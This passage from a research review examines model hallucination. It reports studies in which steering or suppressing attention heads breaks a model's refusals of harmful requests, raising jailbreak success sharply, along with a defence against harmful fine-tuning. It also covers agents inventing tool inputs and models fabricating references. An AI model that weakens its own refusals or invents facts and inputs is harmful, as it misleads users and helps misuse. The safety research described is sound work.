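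Neither paper repeated the test with harmful requests, so the evidence that H-Neurons affect jailbreaks still comes only from the original study. The later work has weakened the evidence that these neurons cause hallucination.

### Steering towards truth and away from refusal

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful made it easier to jailbreak. If a general pressure to comply caused both hallucination and jailbreaks, the model should have become harder to jailbreak.

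They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait before reporting a missing person. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to these questions, restricting it to shift a layer's output along only one direction. Adding this direction pushed the model towards false answers, and subtracting it pushed the model towards true ones. They then gave the model harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks and had a separate model, Llama Guard 3, judge the replies.

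| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success on AdvBench | Attack success on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (towards falsehood) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 (towards truth) | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The strongest steering added 11.7 points of accuracy and removed most of the model's resistance to harmful requests. Accuracy and attack success barely changed up to a strength of −2, and most of the rise in attack success came between −2 and −4. Two published methods for making models more truthful, ITI and TruthX, also raised attack success in the same model. Mahmoud and colleagues report attack success rates on AdvBench of 26%, 9% and 21% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with ITI applied.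 They give no figures for those models without ITI, so the size of any increase is unknown.

To explain the trade-off, they examined the model's attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

Suppose switching off a head lowers the first log-probability by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. C is then +0.3, so the head was supporting the wrong answer. The researchers did the same for harmful requests, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply, to find heads that support refusal. Many heads appeared on both lists. When they suppressed the top 20 shared heads, attacks succeeded more often.

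This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. In both tests the model chose between options A and B, so a head that helps it choose a letter might appear on both lists whatever the subject. The refusal test used only 157 requests on which the steering had already broken the model's refusals, which makes the test more likely to find heads that the steering affects. The 20 heads were selected because they support refusal, so suppressing them should weaken refusal whether or not they also promote falsehoods. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the result only with the unaltered model, not with one in which 20 other heads were suppressed.

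They also propose a way to protect refusal when a developer fine-tunes a model. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the shared heads that are specific to refusal. At each step of training, they remove the part of the update that would alter those features:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here *g* is the update that ordinary training would make, and Π(g) is the part of it along the refusal features. If an update would move the model 3 units along a refusal feature and 4 units in an unrelated direction, only the movement in the unrelated direction remains.

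The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama on commonsense questions mixed with harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% with their method, which lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. Protecting randomly chosen features left the attack success rate at 40%, so the choice of features mattered. With clean data, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% to 36.5%, and attack success on AdvBench fell slightly below its original level.

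That last result suggests truthfulness and refusal can improve together, even if they share some heads. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't apply the method to the steering in the table above, so they haven't shown that it removes the trade-off they found.

### An argument from optimisation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, make a more theoretical case for a connection. They define a loss for each failure, which is a number that falls as the failure becomes more complete, and argue that the two losses behave alike. The jailbreak loss is −log p, where *p* is the probability of the harmful reply that the attacker wants. For each word of the reply, the hallucination loss is

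−log A_t + λ · (sum of log A_j over every other input word)

where A_t is the share of the model's attention on a target word, each A_j is the share on another word, and λ sets the importance of drawing attention away from the others. This treats hallucination as attention to the wrong part of the input.

The paper's first proposition is that the two losses converge to the same value as attention concentrates on the target word, the output concentrates on the harmful reply, and λ shrinks to zero. Both losses approach zero because the proposition assumes that both targets have almost been reached. If the model puts 99% of its attention on the target word, −log 0.99 is about 0.01, and giving the harmful reply a probability of 99% produces the same value. This agreement isn't evidence of a shared cause, since the losses for playing chess and translating French would also agree once a model had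 nearly mastered both.

Even this agreement fails if λ stays at a fixed positive value. If λ is 1 and the target gets 99% of the attention, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over ten other words, the hallucination loss is about −69. The printed conditions for the jailbreak loss are also too weak. They require the scores of all other words to shrink to zero relative to the target's score, but a word with a score of zero still gets some probability. In a vocabulary of 32,000 words, if the target scores 10 and every other word scores 0, the target's probability is only 41% and the loss is 0.9.

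The second proposition compares the gradients of the two losses, which show how to change the input to reduce each loss fastest. Jin and colleagues argue that the gradients align when λ is sufficiently large, because both contain the same term for how attention shifts. But the first proposition needs λ near zero, so no single version of the hallucination loss satisfies both. The shared term is also unsurprising, because it appears in the gradient of any loss that depends on the model's attention, including one for giving a correct answer.

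The researchers tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models with about 7 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. They used 50 commonsense prompts with the images switched off. Both losses fell over 80 steps of optimisation, as expected. The similarity between the gradients was above 0.93, where 1 means identical. This is high, but the researchers don't compare it with the similarity to an unrelated loss's gradient. The tests also measure where attention goes, but not whether the model then says anything false.

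Their tests of defences are more persuasive. They took two methods designed to reduce hallucination and two designed to prevent jailbreaks, and tested all four on both problems. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with image input turned on.

| Method | Designed to reduce | Right answers on HallusionBench | Attack success with FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
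| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Every method helped with both problems, and the pattern was the same in MiniGPT-4. This agrees with Gao and colleagues and conflicts with Mahmoud and colleagues. But FigStep hides a harmful instruction in a picture of text, and HallusionBench tests whether a model misreads images. A method that changes how a model uses an image could help with both for that reason alone. Jin and colleagues also don't report how often the defended models refused harmless requests, so some of the safety gain may come from models that refuse more requests of every kind. Neither problem would necessarily carry over to a text-only model.

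### Training one trait and measuring others

Another test is to train a model to have one fault and check for others, which should appear if they share a single underlying disposition. Researchers working with Anthropic tried this in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found directions in each model's activations for malice, sycophancy and hallucination by comparing replies that showed each trait with replies that didn't. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of each trait and measured all three.

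Training on one trait could raise the others, and even training on flawed solutions to mathematics problems made a model's replies more malicious. This supports some connection between making things up and behaving badly. It doesn't establish that a pressure to comply is the connection, because a malicious reply may go against what the user wants. A model might instead learn from bad examples of any kind to give bad replies. Malice is also different from giving in to a jailbreak, so the result bears on safety training only indirectly.

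### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues found that strengthening neurons linked to hallucination made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering a model away from falsehood also made it more willing to help with such requests. These findings conflict, which may be partly because the two studies define hallucination differently.

Gao and colleagues selected questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. The model had probably never learned many of the answers, so it should have abstained. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as a false statement by a model that has access to the correct facts. They used questions about misconceptions, to which the model should give the true answer. Making a model less willing to answer would help when it lacks the facts, but could hurt when it is asked about misconceptions.

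Both studies may therefore have changed how readily a model gives a substantive answer. A model that answers more readily would guess more often about missing facts, correctly answer more questions it would otherwise have avoided, and help with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues would record this change as more hallucination, while Mahmoud and colleagues would record it as more truthfulness. Both can increase together, as they did when OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than o1 to questions about people.

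This explanation depends on how Mahmoud and colleagues scored TruthfulQA. If they gave credit only for correct answers, a model could score higher by declining fewer questions. They don't define the accuracy figure in their steering results or report how many questions the model answered incorrectly and how many it declined.

Damage from strong steering could also explain much of their result. Some of the steered replies are garbled, with openings such as "I'm't excited to talk about a virus". If the accuracy score came from questions with four options, random guessing would score 25%, so a model broken by steering could rise from 14.4% to about 26% without becoming more truthful. The judgements of harm are also imperfect. One of the successful attacks that Mahmoud and colleagues list for ITI is a guide to lighting a campfire that advises clearing away debris and keeping the fire under control.

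To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each steering strength, and measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. They would also need to steer along random directions with equal strength and check that the model could still do ordinary tasks. If weakening one mechanism reduced wrong answers and harmful compliance without reducing right answers or performance on ordinary tasks, that would be good evidence for a shared cause. None of these studies reports all of those measurements.

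All of them also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none tested a frontier model. The three larger models that Gao and colleagues tested changed less on average than the smaller ones, so the effects may be even weaker in the systems most people use.

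## How often current models make things up on benchmarks

Benchmarks can test frontier models directly because they require only a model's replies, not its internal activations. But their results vary widely, even for a single model. Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from about 1% to 81%.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the lowest figure, which comes from LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented subjects. Its own benchmark gives 65%. ZDNet Korea's article *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, written with the help of AI tools, reports 51% in GhostCite, a study of academic references that models supplied. The highest figure is from Jackson and colleagues.

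| Test | What the model does | Rate for GPT-5 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Writes long answers on well-documented subjects | About 1% | Claims |
| SimpleQA | Answers short factual questions from memory | 40% | All questions |
| GhostCite | Supplies references in computer science | 51% | References |
| HalluHard | Gives detailed answers with sources | 65% | Claims, or whole replies for programming |
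| AA-Omniscience | Answers expert questions from memory | 81% | Responses that were not fully correct |

The tests used different versions and settings of GPT-5, but differences in the questions and in what each rate is a percentage of probably matter more. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, which is 81% of the questions it didn't get fully right. Web search also affects the rate. With it, GPT-5 gets about 95% of SimpleQA right, so its error rate there is at most about 5%. Error rates are therefore useful for comparing models only when the test and conditions are the same.

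### Expert questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues use a program that drafts questions from authoritative sources and then revises them. For example, the program added a court and a year to an ambiguous question about contract law. It also discards questions about incidental details, such as the date a documentation page was last modified. The remaining questions have one short, exact answer and are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert.

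In the first edition of Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark, in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) above zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. By 1 November 2026, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised benchmark with 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46.

Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model. Its net score was 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. Out of every 100 questions, there were 32 it didn't get right, and it gave wrong answers to 22 of those, a hallucination rate of about 69%. The table uses the same reasoning for four other models, so some of its figures are approximate and the rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

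| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 improves on Opus 4.1 mainly through greater knowledge. It gave 32 more right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, but its hallucination rate is higher because it abstained less.

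Carbon abstained about as often as Opus 4.1 but was much better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Of its answers that were either fully right or wrong, about 93% were right, compared with 54% for Opus 4.1 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Knowing more would raise this figure even if a model abstained at random. Judging by accuracy, though, Carbon knows less than Fable 5.1, so it must also be better at abstaining when it would be wrong. Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a right answer does nearly twice as much good as a wrong one does harm.

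Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. With 50% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, it would have scored 48 and tied for second. Its hallucination rate is low because it almost always abstains or gives a partly right answer when it lacks the full one.

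The choice of denominator may also have confused the press. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate for Carbon far below the 11% that Artificial Analysis gave on 1 November. Carbon answered roughly 4.6% of all questions wrongly, so Voss may have used a rate calculated over all questions. Voss may also have given Carbon the figure for Argon, or Artificial Analysis may have revised its results in the 7 November update that Voss cites.

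### How much of the rise is real

The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, which lowered most models' scores. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Removing 20 of the questions it got right would lower its accuracy from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate would stay at 50%, because that measure ignores right answers. Net scores would therefore probably have risen even more on the original questions.

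Some of the rise in scores, however, may come from how Jackson and colleagues chose those questions rather than from progress. They tried the questions on models from several developers in 2025 and used the results to keep the test difficult, which tends to select questions that those particular models happened to get wrong. A later model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps would therefore score higher.

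Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. But across 86 models, the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it hallucinates. In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low hallucination rate of 22%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, but it scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, while the two leading models scored 57. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that independent evaluators found significantly fewer hallucinations in OpenAI's flagship model from September, but no major advance overall.

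### What web search changes

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to resemble a common way of using chatbots, in which people ask for explanations, follow up on the replies and let the model search the web. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads each reply and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

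An automatic judge takes five claims from each reply, looks for the cited sources and reads the relevant passages, including those in PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if it finds either of two kinds of error. In a reference error, the source doesn't exist or the model gets its details wrong. In a content error, the source doesn't support the claim. For example, one model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claims that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

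Programming is scored differently because code rarely cites sources. The judge checks each reply for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds even one. The table gives the percentage of claims that contained a hallucination or, for programming, the percentage of replies.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
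|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by just under a third. Most of the benefit was in research and medicine. But Claude's rate rose slightly on programming, as did GPT-5.2's on legal cases, so search doesn't reliably make a model more accurate on every subject.

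Search also reduced reference errors by a larger proportion than content errors. On the research questions, it cut Claude's reference errors from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell by a similar proportion, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real paper, but about half of its claims contained something the paper didn't support.

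Fan and colleagues suggest that access to sources explains part of this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopaedic sources. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources it could read.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it, so the 60% figure isn't the share of Claude's claims that were false. Without search, the model has to recall both a fact and a publication where it appears, which is much harder than recalling the fact alone. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% about content. The two annotators agreed with each other about content 92.5% of the time.

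Newer and larger models did better on HalluHard even without search. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2. Greater knowledge is one likely reason, but a model can also lower its rate by making safer claims. The judge takes the same number of claims from a vague reply as from a detailed one, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out the details it is most likely to get wrong.

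Reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it, though the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude's rate was about 45% at every setting. More reasoning tended to produce longer replies with more sources, and so more opportunities for error.

### Obscure facts and repeated mistakes

On the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation continued. Each time a model writes a reply, it receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes, and can treat those mistakes as fact. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again later. On programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because those conversations become narrower, moving from a request to build something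 to a request to fix one function.

A separate experiment used 350 short questions to find out which facts models invent. For art and research, models were asked the same kinds of question about made-up works and about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often abstained on the made-up works, but invented answers about the obscure ones.

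Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess a chance of being right, while a made-up work usually leaves none. This agrees with the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in an older Claude model, in which a familiar name suppresses the default of declining to answer. So a test of abstention that uses only made-up names will make a model look more cautious than it is. Users often ask for details about obscure things and seldom ask about things that don't exist.

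The effect of reasoning on these short questions depended on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure works, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often with it. Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on solvable problems made models abstain less, but GPT-5.2's result suggests that training a model to reason doesn't have to have this effect.

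### Tests that supply the facts, or leave them out

A summarisation test puts the necessary facts in the prompt, so a model's errors can't be blamed on missing knowledge. The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara has compared models since 2023 using HHEM, a separate model that detects unsupported statements. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents for a model to answer from.) Because existing detectors had limitations, the company then developed FaithJudge, in which a language model judges replies using examples of hallucinations that people have marked. FaithJudge also covers question answering and turning data into text.

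Vectara has since introduced a more detailed leaderboard too. Such changes may make the results more trustworthy, but they also mean new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A better detector can find more hallucinations in the same summaries, so a higher rate on a new leaderboard needn't mean models have become worse.

Another objection, from Fan and colleagues, is that these tests also measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that corrects a wrong date in the supplied text has written an unfaithful summary, but only because it used information from outside the text. Training a model to stick to the supplied text could lower its hallucination rate on summaries without making it any less likely to invent a birthday.

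On at least one test with a controlled set of facts, newer models did no better than older ones. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds, some of them laid out on a grid. On the hardest grid problems, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. GPT-5.5, released a year later, had 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8%. On questions about people, however, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor.

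The differences between the averages are small, however, and the rates vary widely by type of problem. On one type, o3's rate was 14% and Opus 4.6's was 46%, while on another they were 26% and 9%. The comparison also covers only 12 combinations of level and text format, each of which had caused at least five models to hallucinate at least 20% of the time. It leaves out the easier problems, where newer models may have improved.

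Other tests leave out something the model needs. OpenAI's training on questions about missing images seems to have worked well, since gpt-5-thinking gave far fewer deceptive replies to them than o3 did. Failures on questions with a missing premise seem harder to fix. BullshitBench has 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. A good reply points out that there is no reason to expect a connection.

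The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of these questions, roughly the same share as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, objected to only about 35%. Anthropic's Claude models did best. Peter Gostev, who reported the results, thinks that reasoning models often spend the extra time justifying the nonsense. He speculates that the later stages of training explain why some developers' models do better. That would be consistent with the experiments in which small changes to post-training greatly changed how often models abstained, but the benchmark can't separate the effects of training from those of other differences between the models.

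### Have models stopped inventing references?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The recent models rarely invented references, although some still did.

This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. If they measured fake references as a share of all references, the finding would expire when that share fell to 11%.

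By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. The expired findings include miscounting letters and inventing references. Hallucinating about niche subjects, inventing software packages and being susceptible to jailbreaks had only weakened. An expired finding can still be true of particular models, because the classification depends on the overall trend.

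UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that modern models more often approve of users' preferences, but Queen and Zou's results don't show a general increase in sycophancy. One effect, in which a model's praise follows what the user prefers, became stronger. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it.

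The study is a blog post without peer review. Its choice of findings may exaggerate how quickly flaws disappear, because developers may fix famous, checkable mistakes faster than mistakes in general. Papers often become widely cited because they report striking failures, and developers have a strong reason to fix well-known failures. Fake references are also easy to detect automatically, and therefore easy to penalise in training.

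A preprint from September found a much higher rate. The 26 models it tested invented 55% of the medical references that researchers requested, according to a Columbia University press release in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The figure for ChatGPT in 2023 was also 55%. The higher rate needn't conflict with the lower one, since the studies used different models, subjects and prompts, and an average over 26 models can hide a few that do well.

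GhostCite had 13 models generate about 375,000 references across 40 areas of computer science, ZDNet Korea reports. The share of fakes varied widely, from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with Claude 4 at 22%. It also rose steeply for recent publication years, reaching almost 99% for references dated 2025. Models have seen little or nothing about the newest papers in training, so without search they can only guess at recent references. The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 predate the newest models in Queen and Zou's study, so part of the difference may be progress.

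That progress helps only people who use the newer models. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia research, said that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023. He thinks the likely cause is wider use of language models, including older ones.

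## Whether agents have become more dependable as they became more capable

An agent can act on a detail it made up as well as state it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes a study in which users' requests left out information that a tool needed. The models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. An agent that did this while booking a flight might buy a ticket for the wrong day.

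An agent's failures are easier to guard against if they always happen on the same tasks. But many benchmarks report only an average from one run of each task, which can't show whether an agent that succeeded at a task would succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

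They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. How far this conclusion holds depends on how they define reliability.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Engineers often have the same concerns when they design aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failures can kill people.

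Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when nothing about the task has changed. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall figure is the average across tasks. The formula gives 1 to an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 to one that succeeds half the time.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance of at least one success in five runs | Chance of five successes in five runs |
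|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | Over 99.99% | 77% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

An agent with an 80% success rate on every task will almost certainly complete a given task at least once in five runs, but it will succeed in all five only about a third of the time. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 also averages 80%, but its outcome consistency is 1. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions and the time and money it spends across runs.

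Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its robustness to rewording is 0.75.

To measure predictability, they asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They calculated calibration and discrimination separately, and combined them as

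1 − average of (c − y)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The squared difference is the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used as part of a training reward.

Safety has a narrow meaning here. It covers how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm could result:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

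The severity of a violation ranges from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95 on safety, and so does one that breaks a rule on 5% of tasks with a severity of 1 each time. Because an average can hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three scores.

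### Which parts improved

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The clearest progress was in calibration and rule compliance. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, stated confidence closer to their actual success rates, although overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these results also depend on how well it detected them.

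Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell the tasks it failed from those it completed, improved much less. An agent needs this ability to pass doubtful cases to a person. On GAIA, discrimination showed no noticeable gain and worsened in some of the most recent models, even though these models had become better at estimating how often they succeed. On τ-bench, it generally rose, but from a low base. Keeping only the results with the highest confidence was better than keeping a random selection for just two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly so.

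The combined predictability score can hide this weakness because it also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always claims 60% confidence scores 0.76. One that succeeds on 90% and always claims 90% scores 0.91, but neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but take them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

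The formula suggests another explanation, which is that a model can lose consistency as it starts to solve hard tasks. A small model that fails a hard task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, while a larger, more useful model that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. The researchers observed something like this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

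Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but their robustness to reworded requests varied widely. Most frontier models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The customer-service tasks in τ-bench allow only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading may do no harm. On GAIA's open-ended questions, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

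These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these figures suggest. With only five runs per task, luck can also raise the score for outcome consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but would average about 0.2 because on some tasks it would succeed or fail four or five times by chance. An earlier preprint of the study also contained an error in calculating outcome consistency, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

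The study's findings are about accidents in ordinary work, so they can't show whether an agent would resist a deliberate attack such as a jailbreak. They also don't cover value alignment, which is whether an agent's goals match what people want. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended.

Reliability still needs to be studied separately from capability. An agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The researchers expect this to remain true for some time because developers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve.

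The objection is stronger for any one task. When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 80% to 99%, its outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.96 without any special work on reliability. Whether users notice depends on whether they keep giving it that task or move on to harder ones.

### Newer models on tasks within their reach

A study from the UK's AI Security Institute gives a more favourable picture. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models perform when given far more computation than usual. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The study also used earlier results from ten models on 71 cybersecurity tasks.

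In this comparison, a task counted as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs, and reliability was the share of runs in which the model solved such a task. By this measure, newer models were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where reliability did not clearly change. On the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. But the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a few of them could have greatly affected the result.

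The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they score the same change differently. The table shows how each study scores a newer model that does better than an older one on a single task.

| Successes in five runs, older model → newer model | Outcome consistency | Share of runs solved, for tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 3 | 1 → 0.04 | Not counted → 60% |
| 2 → 3 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 40% → 60% |
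| 3 → 5 | 0.04 → 1 | 60% → 100% |

The newer model is better in every row, but its outcome consistency rises only in the last row. McFadyen and colleagues' measure doesn't penalise a model when it begins to solve a task, but it omits tasks that the model solves only once or never. Under this measure, fewer failures also mean greater reliability, even if the remaining failures are just as hard to predict.

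Their conditions were also much more forgiving. A model could use millions of tokens (words or parts of words) on one task and submit up to 999 answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs of the main experiment, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. An airline that used an agent to issue refunds would have to deal with every wrong refund, even if the agent eventually issued the correct one.

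In the runs without this feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, because models that found a correct solution kept it. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers added about 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. Some of the reliability in this study therefore depends on having something to check answers against. Programmers often have tests for this, but people asking obscure factual questions usually have no such check.

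Newer models also gained less from splitting the same computation across ten separate attempts. This fits their higher success rate on a single attempt, though with six models the trend is only suggestive.

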